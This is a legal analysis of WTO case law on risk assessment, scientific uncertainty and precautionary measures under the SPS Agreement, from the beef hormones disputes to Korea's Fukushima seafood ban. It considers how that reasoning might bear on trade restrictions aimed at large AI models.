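For substances in food, a risk assessment is an evaluation of their potential to harm human or animal health. The European Communities argued that a government with a "scientific justification" under Article 3.3 did not need one. The WTO Appellate Body conceded that the article was badly drafted, but found that both of the grounds it offers require a risk assessment under Article 5.1. A government is free to choose its level of protection, but the assessment must support the measure it uses to achieve that level.

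The two sides also disagreed about who had to prove what. The panel had put the burden on the government with the measure, partly because so many provisions begin "Members shall ensure that". The WTO Appellate Body reversed this, holding that the usual order of proof applies and the complainant must first make its case under each provision. Calling a provision an exception does not change that order, and the Appellate Body did not regard Article 3.3 as an exception in any case. This rule is more favourable to the regulating government than GATT Article XX(b), under which the respondent has to prove its defence. The reversal did not change the outcome, because the Appellate Body reviewed the record and found that the United States and Canada had made their case on five of the hormones, even though the panel had never required them to.

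### Precaution as an argument of law

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm. The European Communities argued that the principle had become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, or at least a general principle of law. They said that Articles 5.1 and 5.2 (the list of factors for a risk assessment) therefore allowed for caution when scientists disagreed. The United States thought precaution was more an "approach" than a "principle". Canada called it an emerging principle that might become law.

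The WTO Appellate Body declined to decide the precautionary principle's status in international law, which academics, regulators and judges were still debating. It said that taking a position would be "unnecessary, and probably imprudent". It did find that the SPS Agreement does not include the principle as a ground for justifying measures that break the agreement's rules. Nor does the principle release a panel from interpreting the treaty in the ordinary way, unless the text clearly says so. The Appellate Body therefore agreed with the panel that the principle does not override Articles 5.1 and 5.2.

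The rest of the passage helps governments more. The Appellate Body said that the precautionary principle "finds reflection" in Article 5.7, and agreed with the European argument that it need not be confined to that article. It said that Article 3.3 and the agreement's preamble also reflect the principle, because they recognise that a government may be more cautious than international standards. It also told panels judging whether evidence is sufficient to remember that responsible governments usually act with "prudence and precaution" when people's health could suffer irreversible damage, such as death.

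A respondent defending a rule against catastrophic harm would want to quote that last sentence, since no harm is less reversible than mass death. The sentence's legal weight is less clear, because it supports reading the evidence with some sympathy but doesn't specify how much less evidence would be enough. The Appellate Body did not mention the point again when it weighed the cancer studies, and it ruled against the European Communities.

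The European Communities might have had a stronger case under Article 5.7, whose text clearly provides for precaution. But it told the panel that it was not invoking that article, which allows only provisional measures, whereas its ban was permanent.

### Telling a risk from a doubt

The panel had set a demanding test for the risk that a risk assessment must address. It equated a "potential" for harm with a probability of harm, and looked for an "identifiable" or "scientifically identified" risk. The WTO Appellate Body objected that "potential" means possibility, while "probability" implies some threshold of likelihood that the treaty doesn't contain.

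The Appellate Body accepted the panel's requirement of an identifiable risk if it meant that a government must be able to ascertain the risk, because otherwise nobody could know or show that the risk existed. It also agreed that the "theoretical uncertainty" that remains because science can never be absolutely certain that a substance will not harm anyone is not a risk for a government to assess under Article 5.1. But it held that the panel was wrong if it meant that the risk had to reach some minimum size, since the agreement sets no minimum.

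A very small risk can support a measure, but the mere impossibility of proving safety cannot. The Appellate Body gave no further test for telling the two apart, and the distinction is harder to apply in borderline cases. If a panel applied it to AI, a government that argued only that nobody can prove the models are safe would probably fail to justify its measure, however terrible the event it feared. A government that could identify a mechanism for the harm, and some evidence of that mechanism, would have a risk that could be assessed.

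The WTO Appellate Body also rejected the panel's attempt to limit risk assessment to what laboratories can measure. Article 5.2 requires governments to consider production methods, inspection and testing, which biochemists cannot study in a laboratory. The Appellate Body said the risk to be assessed includes the potential for harm in "the real world where people live and work and die".

The real-world risk in this case was that farmers would ignore the instructions for using the hormones. Europe had seen scandals over black-market veterinary drugs, and the European Communities argued that hormones that are safe at the correct dose might be unsafe if misused. The panel classed this concern as "risk management", a policy matter outside the risk assessment. The Appellate Body found no distinction between risk assessment and risk management in the treaty. It held that a government may assess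 the danger of misuse, and of failing to detect it, if that danger arises.

The European Communities then lost the point about abuse of the hormones for lack of evidence. A European Parliament inquiry had reported on the problem in 1989, but nobody gave the panel the studies behind the report. One paper at a 1995 scientific conference offered a framework for analysing abuse but did not examine what happened on farms or at borders. The Appellate Body called this, at best, the beginning of an assessment. On this reasoning, misuse of AI could also count as a real risk, but only after somebody had studied how it would happen.

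### One cancer in a million

Most of the European Communities' evidence fell into two groups. Some studies examined hormone residues in meat from treated cattle and concluded that the hormones were safe when farmers followed good practice. Others, including monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, dealt with hormones in general and showed that they can cause cancer. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that there was a general risk of cancer, but held that the general studies were not specific enough because they did not examine the residues that people eat in beef.

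The European Communities' best evidence about the meat itself came from Dr Lucier, a scientist advising the panel, whom the WTO Appellate Body quotes in a footnote. He said that about 110,000 of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer, and that perhaps several thousand of those cancers were related to oestrogens from all outside sources, including eggs, meat and plants. He estimated that one of the 110,000 cases would come from eating meat that contained oestrogens as a growth promoter, if farmers used them as prescribed.

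Dr Lucier estimated an added risk of one in a million, on top of an existing risk of about 11 in a hundred. The panel described the added risk as a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million and "not a scientifically identified risk". The panel also mistakenly took the estimate to cover all the oestrogen in treated meat, when Dr Lucier meant only the small fraction that the treatment added. The Appellate Body acknowledged the mistake but did not think the panel had acted in bad faith.

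The WTO Appellate Body did not dismiss Dr Lucier's estimate, and observed in another footnote that, if it was realistic, up to 371 of the European Union's 371 million inhabitants could get cancer from treated meat. This overstates what Dr Lucier said. He was speaking of women, so the total would be nearer 190 cases, spread over whole lifetimes.

Dr Lucier's estimate still failed, though not because it was so low. He did not claim that it came from research he had done or supervised on hormone residues in treated beef. The Appellate Body found that a single divergent opinion of this kind was "not reasonably sufficient to overturn" the specific studies, all of which reached the opposite conclusion.

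This reasoning fits poorly with the passage on minority opinions four paragraphs earlier, which the Appellate Body later applied in *EC–Asbestos*. There it was most willing to let a government rely on a minority opinion where the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent. If such an opinion must first "overturn" the majority, the permission to rely on it means very little. The better reading is that Dr Lucier's estimate was rejected because it lacked relevant studies, and that a minority view with such studies might have been accepted. But the Appellate Body's wording supports either reading.

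There was almost no evidence on MGA. The United States and Canada knew of studies but refused to submit them, saying they were confidential and commercially owned, and the Appellate Body did not think the panel had a duty to ask for them. The European Communities relied on research into the wider family of hormones that includes progesterone, but did not show how closely MGA resembled the others. It lost on this hormone too because it had no risk assessment for it. Under Article 5.1, missing evidence counts against the government that imposed the ban, even when its opponents hold the data.

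In other respects, the WTO Appellate Body made the duty lighter than the panel had. It held that "based on" means an objective relationship in which the assessment reasonably supports the measure. A government may rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation, and its legislators need not have read it before they voted. But no assessment from any source reasonably supported the beef ban, so the ban breached Articles 5.1 and 3.3.

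The WTO Appellate Body rejected the panel's inference that the ban was really meant to protect European beef producers. The panel had noticed that European farmers could still give piglets carbadox, a feed additive that causes cancer by damaging genes, while the rules for beef allowed no trace of added hormones. The Appellate Body agreed that the European Communities could not justify the difference, but it found no disguised restriction on trade, because there was evidence of deep public anxiety about hormones and the ban applied to European farmers too. The ban still had to be based on a risk assessment, even though its purpose was sincere.

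### The second ban and respectable science

The European Communities kept its ban, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against 116.8 million dollars of European trade a year and Canada against 11.3 million Canadian dollars. The European Communities had commissioned 17 studies, and its scientific committee reviewed the evidence in opinions issued in 1999, 2000 and 2002. A 2003 directive made the ban on oestradiol-17β permanent, relying on the committee's risk assessment. It made the ban on the other five hormones provisional, under Article 5.7, because the committee thought the available information inadequate for a full assessment.

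The European Communities said that it now complied with the 1998 ruling. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their sanctions, so the European Communities brought a complaint against them. The panel in that case examined the new ban and found both parts of it inconsistent with the SPS Agreement.

The panel consulted six scientists. Where they disagreed, it sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the opinion it found most specific and best argued. The WTO Appellate Body held that the panel had wrongly made its own risk assessment instead of reviewing the government's. A panel should ask only whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support the government's assessment, not whether the assessment is correct.

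The Appellate Body set out how a panel should review the science behind a measure. The panel identifies the measure's scientific basis and checks that it comes from a qualified and respected source. The view may be a minority one, but its methods must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate science by the standards of scientists in that field. The panel then asks whether the reasoning is objective and coherent and whether the evidence supports the government's particular conclusions. Finally, it decides whether the results sufficiently warrant the measure. Experts may help with each step, but the panel shouldn't ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

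In the dispute over oestradiol, the European committee had concluded that the hormone is genotoxic (it damages genetic material) and that no safe level could therefore be set. Some of the panel's experts said that the evidence from living animals did not support this. But Dr Cogliano told the panel that nobody had demonstrated either the European belief that no safe threshold could be identified or the American and Canadian belief that one existed, and that these were different assumptions for interpreting the same evidence. Dr Guttenplan thought that the European Communities had thoroughly identified the potential for harm, though he called the evidence of actual harm weak and noted that there were basically no studies comparing people who ate treated beef with similar people who didn't.

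The panel summarised such remarks and then ruled against the European Communities without explaining why the remarks did not help its case. The WTO Appellate Body found that this fell short of an objective assessment of the facts. It criticised the panel for recording that three experts, Dr Guttenplan among them, saw no appreciable risk of cancer from the residues, because it was not for the panel or its experts to decide whether the risk was appreciable. It also ruled that the panel had denied the European Communities a fair process by relying on two of those three, Drs Boisseau and Boobis, who had taken part in JECFA's work on the hormones.

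This is much more generous than the treatment of Dr Lucier ten years earlier. A respondent with a published assessment by qualified scientists no longer has to show that most of their colleagues agree, or that the panel's experts find the danger significant. The assessment must still meet the standards of its field, which may be hard to show where the field is young and its members dispute the methods.

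### When evidence is insufficient

The WTO Appellate Body explained the four conditions in Article 5.7. A government may adopt a provisional measure only where the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, and only on the basis of available pertinent information. To keep the measure, it must also seek the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk and review the measure within a reasonable period of time.

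Evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether quantitative or qualitative. Disagreement among scientists does not by itself make evidence insufficient, since a government can often assess a risk despite it. The possibility of further research doesn't either, because more research is always possible. But if a qualified and respected opinion shows that the existing evidence no longer supports an objective conclusion about the risk, a government may act provisionally on that opinion.

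The Appellate Body read the second condition as requiring some evidence that a risk may exist and a rational relationship between that evidence and the measure. Where no pertinent information points to a risk, even a provisional ban is unwarranted. The Appellate Body therefore rejected the European Communities' argument that every measure must fall under either Article 5.1 or Article 5.7, which would have made a provisional measure available whenever a full assessment was impossible. It has called Article 5.7 a "safety valve" for cases with some evidence of danger but too little for a full assessment.

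The last two conditions stop a provisional measure from becoming permanent by neglect. A government should be able to say what information is missing and how it will look for it. It must make its best efforts but need not promise results. The WTO Appellate Body described insufficient evidence as a temporary state that should end once the research is done. It also recognised that a government will act on limited information in an emergency, and said a panel should take this into account when judging the government's later efforts.

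The hardest question was how science that was once sufficient for a risk assessment can become insufficient. JECFA had already assessed all six hormones, and the panel reasoned that the science could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called into question the fundamentals of existing knowledge.

The WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel on when new evidence can make settled science insufficient. It placed scientific change on a spectrum from small advances to rare paradigm shifts. Small advances would not make settled evidence insufficient, but requiring a paradigm shift would be too inflexible. New evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the older evidence still permits an objective assessment. An international assessment such as JECFA's is evidence that the science is sufficient, but it doesn't settle the matter, especially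 for a government that has chosen a higher level of protection.

The panel had also held that the chosen level of protection has no bearing on whether the evidence is sufficient. The Appellate Body thought this too absolute, because a more cautious government may need to answer questions that the international experts never asked. But it added that a country cannot declare the evidence insufficient just because it wants a high level of protection, even zero risk.

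### A dispute without a verdict

Because of the panel's errors, the WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel's rulings against both the permanent and the provisional ban, but it did not decide for itself whether the 2003 ban was lawful. It cannot hear evidence, so it decides such questions only when the panel's findings or undisputed facts are sufficient. Here the parties disputed nearly every fact, and the panel had weighed the facts by the wrong standard. The 1998 ruling stayed in force, and the Appellate Body recommended that the parties start the WTO's procedure for checking compliance without delay.

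No panel ever ruled conclusively on whether Europe's revised ban complied with WTO law. In 2009 the European Communities and the United States agreed that Europe would open a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle and the United States would scale back its sanctions. Canada later reached a similar settlement. The ban outlasted the litigation, but Europe faced years of trade retaliation for keeping it.

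### Objections to the two rulings

Alan Sykes argued in *Domestic Regulation, Sovereignty, and Scientific Evidence Requirements* (2002) that when the science is seriously uncertain, a treaty cannot both require scientific evidence and leave governments free to choose their level of protection. A tribunal that enforces the evidence requirement limits how much risk a government may refuse, while one that defers to the government makes the requirement meaningless. The hormones rulings seem to support his argument, since the first leaned towards enforcement and the second towards deference.

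Robert Howse's *Democracy, Science, and Free Trade* (2000) had offered a more hopeful account. It argues that rules like these can improve democratic decisions about risk, because a government has to find out what is known and tell its citizens, who may still choose to be cautious. The 2008 standard fits this account fairly well, because it tests the quality of the reasoning and leaves the choice to the government. Howse's account is a better answer to Sykes where there is research to reason about than where a danger is too new for anyone to have studied it.

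Defenders of the ban can also object that the 1998 ruling required evidence that precaution is supposed to do without. Cancers may take decades to appear, and hardly anyone had compared people who ate treated beef with people who did not. Article 5.7 exists for this situation, and the European Communities chose not to use it. This partly answers the objection, but Article 5.7 is meant for gaps that research will eventually close. Some gaps may stay open for a very long time, and the Appellate Body did not say what happens to a provisional measure when honest research keeps failing to resolve the question.

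The worry for exporters is that the 2008 standard is too lenient, since a determined government can usually find a reputable scientist who shares its fears. The Appellate Body also requires that the scientist's conclusions follow from the evidence and be strong enough to warrant the measure. But the Appellate Body never applied those checks to the beef ban, so the dispute doesn't show how strict they are in practice.

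## How have other food and plant health cases separated uncertainty from speculation?

In the beef hormones disputes, the Appellate Body distinguished risks that a government can assess from the theoretical uncertainty that research can never remove, but it gave little guidance on concerns that fall between the two. Five other cases under the SPS Agreement offer more guidance. They concerned diseased fish, blighted apples (twice), genetically modified crops and radioactive seafood, and the regulating government lost all but the seafood case.

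### Likelihood and possibility

From 1975, Australia banned imports of dead salmon unless it had been treated in a way the Director of Quarantine thought likely to stop disease. According to the WTO's *Australia* (1998), the Appellate Body's report in *Australia–Salmon*, the Director allowed commercial imports of heat-treated salmon but not uncooked salmon. Canada wanted to sell uncooked salmon, so Australian officials studied the risk that wild Pacific salmon would bring in infections. Their 1995 draft would have allowed headless, gutted fish under certain conditions, but the final version, in December 1996, recommended keeping the ban, and the Director agreed.

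Rodgers, an expert adviser to the panel, said that the draft had evaluated the data and found a negligible risk, while the final report gave more weight to what was unknown. The panel found that this extra caution sometimes produced "general and vague statements of mere possibility".

Those statements weren't enough, because the SPS Agreement defines risk assessment differently for different dangers. For pests and diseases, a government must evaluate the "likelihood" that they will enter, establish themselves or spread, along with the damage that would follow, whereas the hormones disputes required it to evaluate only the "potential" for harm. The WTO Appellate Body read likelihood as probability, so a government has to say, in words or numbers, how probable the disease is without its measure and with each measure it might adopt. The Appellate Body added that "some" evaluation of likelihood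 is not enough, and that unknown and uncertain elements don't excuse a government from the assessment.

Australia's final report failed on both counts. It covered 24 diseases and listed ways of reducing the risk, such as restricting where the fish came from, but it did not seriously compare how well the policy options would work. The ban was therefore not based on a proper risk assessment.

The panel had also remarked that a risk assessment cannot start from "zero risk", because nearly every import carries some remote possibility of harm and every import ban would then be justified. The European Communities worried that this would stop governments from aiming at zero risk. The Appellate Body answered that choosing a level of protection is separate from evaluating a risk. A government may aim at zero risk, but it must still show an ascertainable risk.

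Australia had told the panel that it wanted to reduce the risk to "very low levels", not to zero, although its ban allowed no risk at all. The panel inferred Australia's aim from the ban. The Appellate Body rejected this approach because the level of protection is the objective and the measure is the instrument for achieving it. But it also found that governments have an implied duty to state the objective. They may state it in words, but if the words are too vague to test an alternative measure against, a panel may infer the level of protection from the measure.

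Australia also lost because it treated similar risks inconsistently. It let in frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, often with few controls, though the evidence suggested that they were at least as risky as the salmon. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that this difference was arbitrary and that the salmon ban was a disguised restriction on trade. A government that adopted Measure A would face a similar comparison if it banned large models but left equally dangerous smaller ones on sale, though under the opening clause of the health exceptions.

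After the defeat, Australia could still restrict salmon imports. It replaced the ban with new import rules in July 1999, as Taylor recounts, and Canada challenged those too. Australia had improved its scientific analysis, and this time the panel found that all but one of the provisions rested on appropriate analysis.

### Following the danger step by step

Fire blight is a bacterial disease of apples, pears and some garden plants. It was first reported in New York in 1793 and had reached New Zealand by 1919, Britain by 1957 and Egypt by 1964. Japan said it had never had the disease, and the United States accepted this for the purposes of *Japan–Apples*. To keep the disease out, Japan accepted American apples only from approved orchards in Washington and Oregon. According to the WTO's *Japan* (2003), each orchard needed a buffer zone 500 metres wide and at least three inspections a year, and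 one diseased tree in the zone disqualified the orchard. Growers also had to disinfect the apples, the harvesting containers and the packing house with chlorine.

The United States said it exported only ripe apples with no symptoms. The panel split the route from an American orchard to a Japanese tree into steps and considered the evidence on each.

| Step | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| A ripe apple with no symptoms is infected | Unlikely, and nobody had established it |
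| Such an apple carries the bacteria on its skin | Very rare |
| Bacteria in an infected apple survive storage and shipping | Possible |
| The bacteria pass from the imported apple to a host plant | Unlikely, and no experiment had shown it |

The panel called the overall risk negligible and Japan's conditions "clearly disproportionate" to it. The measure therefore had no rational relationship to the science, so Japan was maintaining it without sufficient scientific evidence. The WTO Appellate Body upheld the finding but noted that other cases may call for ways of testing the evidence other than splitting a danger into steps.

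This method makes it hard to defend a rule against a harm that would occur only if several things went wrong in turn. Japan could show that bacteria survive a sea voyage, but this didn't help much because Japan lacked sufficient evidence for the next step. A complainant could break down an AI catastrophe scenario in the same way, asking for evidence that a model has the dangerous ability, that somebody would use that ability or lose control of the model, and that existing defences would then fail.

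Japan argued that unripe or infected apples might be exported by mistake or fraud. The Appellate Body held that Japan had to prove this. The experts called the risk "small" or "debatable", and the record did not show that the United States had ever shipped such apples to Japan. Japan also argued that the United States should have to disprove every hypothesis behind the measure, even an unlikely or theoretical one, but the Appellate Body found no basis for that.

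Japan's other argument was about precaution. Nobody knew how fire blight had crossed the oceans, so Japan thought it prudent to suspect every route, including apples. It said the panel should have assessed the evidence from this cautious standpoint instead of following the experts. The Appellate Body replied that a panel must assess the facts objectively and does not have to give precedence to the importing government's approach to risk.

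Japan's 1999 risk assessment was too general. It grouped together all the plants that can carry fire blight, although nursery stock is known to spread the disease and fruit is not. The Appellate Body explained that a "risk of cancer" has no legal significance until it is linked to a cause, such as smoking cigarettes. By the same reasoning, a study concluding that advanced AI is dangerous would give Measure A little support unless it tied the danger to models above 10^26 operations.

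### Putting a number on "negligible"

Australia had banned New Zealand's apples since 1921 because of fire blight. When it offered to admit them, it attached conditions to guard against fire blight, European canker (a fungal disease) and the apple leafcurling midge. New Zealand thought the conditions excessive and won most of its case, *Australia–Apples* (2010). The Appellate Body dealt with fire blight and the midge.

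Australia's officials had evaluated likelihood, as the salmon ruling seemed to require. They divided each pest's route into steps and gave many of the steps a verbal rating, from "negligible" to "high", each standing for a range of probabilities. A computer then drew numbers from the ranges and combined them. "Negligible" meant that an event would almost certainly not occur, and its range was zero to one in a million. The computer treated every number in the range as equally likely, so the average draw was one in two million.

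The rating's probability of one in two million could apply to each apple. If Australia imported 100 million apples a year, an event with that probability would happen about 50 times a year, although the officials had described it as something that would almost certainly not occur.

The range did include much smaller probabilities, such as one in a billion, at which the event would happen about once in ten years. But when every number between 0 and one in a million is equally likely, the computer draws one in a billion or less only once in a thousand tries. If the true figure were one in a billion, the average draw would be 500 times too high. If two steps in a chain were each overstated that much, the combined probability would be 250,000 times too high.

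The panel found that the range and the way the computer sampled from it exaggerated the risk, and that Australia had justified neither. Australia argued on appeal that experts must use their judgement where data are missing, and that a panel should accept that judgement if it falls within what scientists consider legitimate. The Appellate Body allowed for expert judgement but held that a panel may check whether the reasoning is objective and coherent, including at the intermediate steps. It upheld the finding that the conditions against fire blight and the midge were not based on a proper risk assessment.

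The panel also agreed with New Zealand that Australia could have protected itself with milder measures, partly because the panel had already found Australia's risk assessment exaggerated. The Appellate Body reversed this finding for fire blight and the midge. Showing that a government has overstated a risk doesn't prove that a milder measure would give the protection the government wants, so the complainant has to prove that separately.

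A probability helps to defend an AI rule only if there is evidence for that probability. A made-up upper limit on a tiny probability can decide the result of a calculation, especially one that multiplies the probability by an enormous harm.

### Missing evidence and disputed evidence

Japan's fallback argument in *Japan–Apples* was that if the science did not justify its import conditions, the science must be insufficient, and its measure was provisional under Article 5.7. Japan distinguished "new uncertainty", about a newly discovered danger, from "unresolved uncertainty", about a danger that scientists have long studied without settling the matter. It argued that Article 5.7 should cover both, and that fire blight was a case of unresolved uncertainty. The beef hormones disputes later clarified the conditions for using Article 5.7.

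The WTO Appellate Body replied that Article 5.7 applies when scientific evidence is insufficient, not whenever there is scientific uncertainty, and that the two concepts "are not interchangeable". Scientists had studied fire blight for some 200 years, and the panel's experts had strong and growing confidence in the evidence about apples, so the remaining questions did not prevent an adequate risk assessment.

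The Appellate Body left room for part of Japan's argument by accepting that Article 5.7 can apply where scientists have done a lot of research without producing reliable results. Japan lost because the research on apples was reliable. A government facing a large but inconclusive literature would have a stronger case, and much of the writing about AI risk could be described that way.

The European dispute over genetically modified crops tested the same provision on a new technology. European law required approval before such a crop could be sold, and none was approved between 1999 and 2003. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained, and a panel decided the case, *EC–Biotech*, in 2006. Nobody appealed. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes that the United States also blamed Europe for encouraging some developing countries to restrict these products and obstruct research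 on them. The European Communities said it was defending its right to allow such products onto the market only after carefully assessing the risks.

The panel found that a moratorium existed, although nobody had formally adopted one. According to a summary of the ruling by InforMEA, a United Nations database on environmental law, a group of five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals, and this had affected every application pending in August 2003. The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to delay other decisions, not as a health measure in its own right, so the moratorium did not breach the duty to have a risk assessment. It did breach the duty to complete approval procedures without undue delay. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, published by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, reports that the panel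 found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products at issue.

The European Communities had argued that the science was still developing. The panel answered that a government short of evidence can still decide, by refusing an application provisionally or approving it with conditions, and can revise the decision later. The panel also said that a general moratorium might be justified for a time if new evidence emerged that bore on every product of the kind and officials needed to assess it. A government that paused approvals of AI models after an alarming discovery could cite that remark, though the duty to avoid undue delay belongs to the SPS Agreement and would not itself apply.

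Six member states had also restricted crops that the European Communities had already approved. The National Agricultural Law Center, an American research centre, lists the states as Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. According to a WTO (2006) summary of the ruling, all of these national bans breached the SPS Agreement because none was based on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 did not justify the bans. Europe's own scientific committees had assessed the crops, and the panel took this to show that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment.

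Alexia Herwig, a legal scholar, objected in *Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement?* (2008) that this approach works badly for new technologies. Assessors of a new product can examine only the kinds of harm they have thought of, over the years for which they have data. A panel may then call the evidence sufficient, and a government worried about slow or unforeseen effects can no longer use the provision meant for such concerns.

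The argument for the ruling is that anything new could have slow and unforeseen effects. If that possibility made evidence insufficient, Article 5.7 would cover every recent invention and the duty to assess risks would mean very little. The six governments could also have produced their own assessments, even ones that followed a minority of scientists. The panel did not rule that the crops were safe or condemn the European approval system itself.

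Herwig's objection seems stronger against the panel's reasoning than against its result. The panel thought a government's aims did not affect whether the evidence was sufficient. Two years later, in the second hormones dispute, the Appellate Body found that view too absolute. The national bans would probably still have failed, because the six governments had not shown which questions the earlier assessments left open.

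### A level of protection that is not one number

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, South Korea restricted Japanese seafood, and in 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures. It also demanded extra tests on other Japanese food if inspectors found traces of radioactive caesium or iodine. Japan argued that Korea's measures restricted trade more than their aim required and discriminated against Japanese food. It did not ask the panel to find that the measures lacked a scientific basis.

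Korea had described its aim in three parts, according to the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2019), a Japanese research institute, which cites an analysis by the trade lawyer Tsuyoshi Kawase. Korea wanted radioactivity in food to stay at levels found in the ordinary environment and contamination to be as low as reasonably achievable, and it set a ceiling of 1 millisievert a year on the radiation dose people receive from food.

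Japan proposed that Korea test the fish for caesium and reject any that exceeded a fixed limit. The panel found that this would keep consumers' radiation dose below 1 millisievert a year, and concluded that Korea's measures were stricter than necessary. The Appellate Body reversed that conclusion in 2019 because the panel had accepted that Korea's aim had three parts but had tested Japan's proposal against only the 1 millisievert limit.

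A dose can satisfy one part without satisfying another. If Koreans received 0.9 millisieverts a year under Japan's proposal, their dose would be below the ceiling. But if a further precaution could reasonably reduce the dose to 0.1, 0.9 would not be as low as reasonably achievable.

The Appellate Body also reversed the panel's finding of discrimination. The panel had found similar measured levels of contamination in Japanese food and food from elsewhere, and decided that conditions in the countries were similar. The Appellate Body held that the panel should also have considered conditions in Japan's territory that could contaminate food in the future, even if they had not yet affected the products tested. So a government may take account of a danger that does not yet show up in measurements, provided that it can point to a source, which in this case was a wrecked nuclear plant.

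The ruling left Korea's main restrictions in place, but the Appellate Body did not complete the analysis, so it did not decide whether they were justified. It also did not explain how a panel should test an alternative against a phrase like "as low as reasonably achievable". An exporter could fairly complain that a government can now add such a phrase to its aim and make almost any alternative look inadequate. The best protection against this is the rule in *Australia–Salmon* that a stated aim must be precise enough to apply, but nobody has tested how precise a qualitative aim must be to satisfy that rule.

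### Unknown, improbable and imaginary harm

Together, the cases can be read as supporting three rough categories, though the Appellate Body has never set them out as a scheme.

| Kind of harm | How to recognise it | Treatment under the SPS Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Some evidence points to a danger, but there is too little reliable evidence to assess it | Provisional measures, while the government looks for more |
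| Improbable | The government can trace a route to the harm and say roughly how likely it is | A measure is possible, but a strict one may be out of proportion to a negligible risk |
| Imaginary | The only argument is that nobody can rule the harm out | No measure, however high the level of protection |

Research can move a harm from unknown to improbable. Fire blight carried by fruit might once have been an unknown danger, but by 2003 it was an improbable one. The same happened with genetically modified crops once Europe's committees had assessed them. A government that relies on an unknown harm therefore has a reason to avoid research, since finding no danger may end its right to a provisional measure. It is still obliged to do the research.

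The line between uncertainty and speculation is least settled for improbable harms. The Appellate Body has said since *EC–Hormones* that a risk need not reach any minimum size, and *Australia–Salmon* confirms that a government may aim at zero risk. Yet Japan lost because its strict measure was out of proportion to a negligible risk. If a government may refuse all risk, it is hard to see why a negligible one cannot justify a strict measure. One answer is that Japan lost on the evidence, since at least one step in its causal chain had no experimental support. But the panel described the measure as disproportionate, which suggests instead that a risk can in practice be too small to justify a strict measure, whatever level of protection the government has chosen.

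The cases also differ on whom a panel should believe. In *Japan–Apples*, the panel could follow its own experts over the Japanese government's cautious reading of the evidence. *Australia–Apples* followed the more deferential approach of the second hormones dispute, but Australia still lost because its reasoning was not coherent. A government with a coherent minority view might therefore do better now than Japan did in 2003.

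The agreement's wording also sets different requirements for different kinds of danger. A government that fears a contaminant in food has to show only a potential for harm, while one that fears a fish disease has to evaluate its probability. The agreement can therefore demand a fuller case for protecting fish than for protecting people. An AI catastrophe fits neither category neatly, and each party to a dispute would argue for the one that helped its case.

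The last difficulty is that numbers can make a government's position easier to challenge. Australia put figures on its judgements about apples, and the panel could then show where they were wrong. Korea kept two of its three aims in words, and nobody found a way to measure Japan's proposal against them. The cases differ because Australia's figures were part of a risk assessment, whose reasoning a government has to defend, while Korea's aims described its level of protection, which a government may simply choose. Even so, a cautious lawyer would conclude that a government should hesitate to put a figure on anything it can lawfully describe in words.

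## Does this reasoning, or a general precautionary principle, apply to AI rules?

The SPS Agreement applies to a closed list of dangers: pests and diseases of animals and plants, diseases that animals, plants or their products pass to people, and additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink and animal feed. Software that escapes human control is not on the list. A model that helps somebody build a new virus is not on it either, because the virus would spread from person to person and the model itself would carry no disease. The panel in *EC–Biotech* read the list broadly, treating even genetically modified plants that grow where they are unwanted as pests, but nobody has suggested that the list covers products in general.

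That leaves the two health exceptions, and neither contains anything like Article 5.7, the SPS rule on provisional measures.

### What the missing provision might mean

A complainant would argue that precaution is unavailable under the health exceptions. The SPS Agreement and GATS came out of the same round of negotiations, and the negotiators put a precautionary rule only in the SPS Agreement. They also attached conditions to that rule. A government that bans beef because it fears contamination must keep looking for evidence and reviewing the ban, and it would be odd if a government could ban software indefinitely on equally weak evidence without having to do the same.

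*US–Poultry (China)* (2010) gives this argument some support. The United States had blocked imports of Chinese poultry, and the panel reasoned that the SPS Agreement spells out what Article XX(b) requires of food measures, so a measure that broke the SPS rules on science could not be justified under the exception. The complainant would want to extend this reasoning beyond food measures, so that evidence too weak for the SPS Agreement would also be too weak for the exceptions.

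The respondent would reply that the health exceptions don't require a risk assessment, so a government relying on them needs no exemption from that duty. The SPS Agreement supports this reply. Its preamble describes the agreement as elaborating rules for applying Article XX(b), and Article 2.4 presumes that a food measure that complies with the agreement also satisfies that exception. A lawful provisional measure under Article 5.7 is therefore presumed to be "necessary to protect" life or health, so that test cannot always require complete scientific evidence.

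The respondent has the stronger argument here, but gains less from it than it might seem. The health exceptions, unlike the SPS Agreement, put the burden of proof on the respondent, so a government with little evidence may find their informal rule harder to satisfy than the SPS Agreement's formal one. The government could also weaken the complaint about permanent bans by writing a research programme and a review date into its law, though neither exception requires them.

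The agreement on product standards, which might apply to phones or cars containing a large model, falls somewhere in between. Article 2.2 lists "available scientific and technical information" among the things to consider when assessing a risk. The word "available" suggests that a government may act on the information it has, but the article doesn't cover cases where it has very little.

### From beef to asbestos to online betting

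In *EC–Asbestos*, the Appellate Body followed *EC–Hormones* in holding that a government need not quantify a risk and may rely on qualified scientists who hold a minority view. These principles concern how to treat scientific evidence and do not depend on the wording of the SPS Agreement. The Appellate Body did not adopt the duties that come from that wording, such as the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment.

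A panel in an AI dispute would probably borrow in the same selective way. The holding that theoretical uncertainty is not a risk should carry over, because a measure cannot "protect" people from something that nobody has shown to be a danger. It is less clear whether the deferential standard from the second hormones dispute would. That standard governs how a panel reviews a government's risk assessment, and under the health exceptions there may be no assessment to review. A respondent that published one anyway would have a much stronger claim to that deference.

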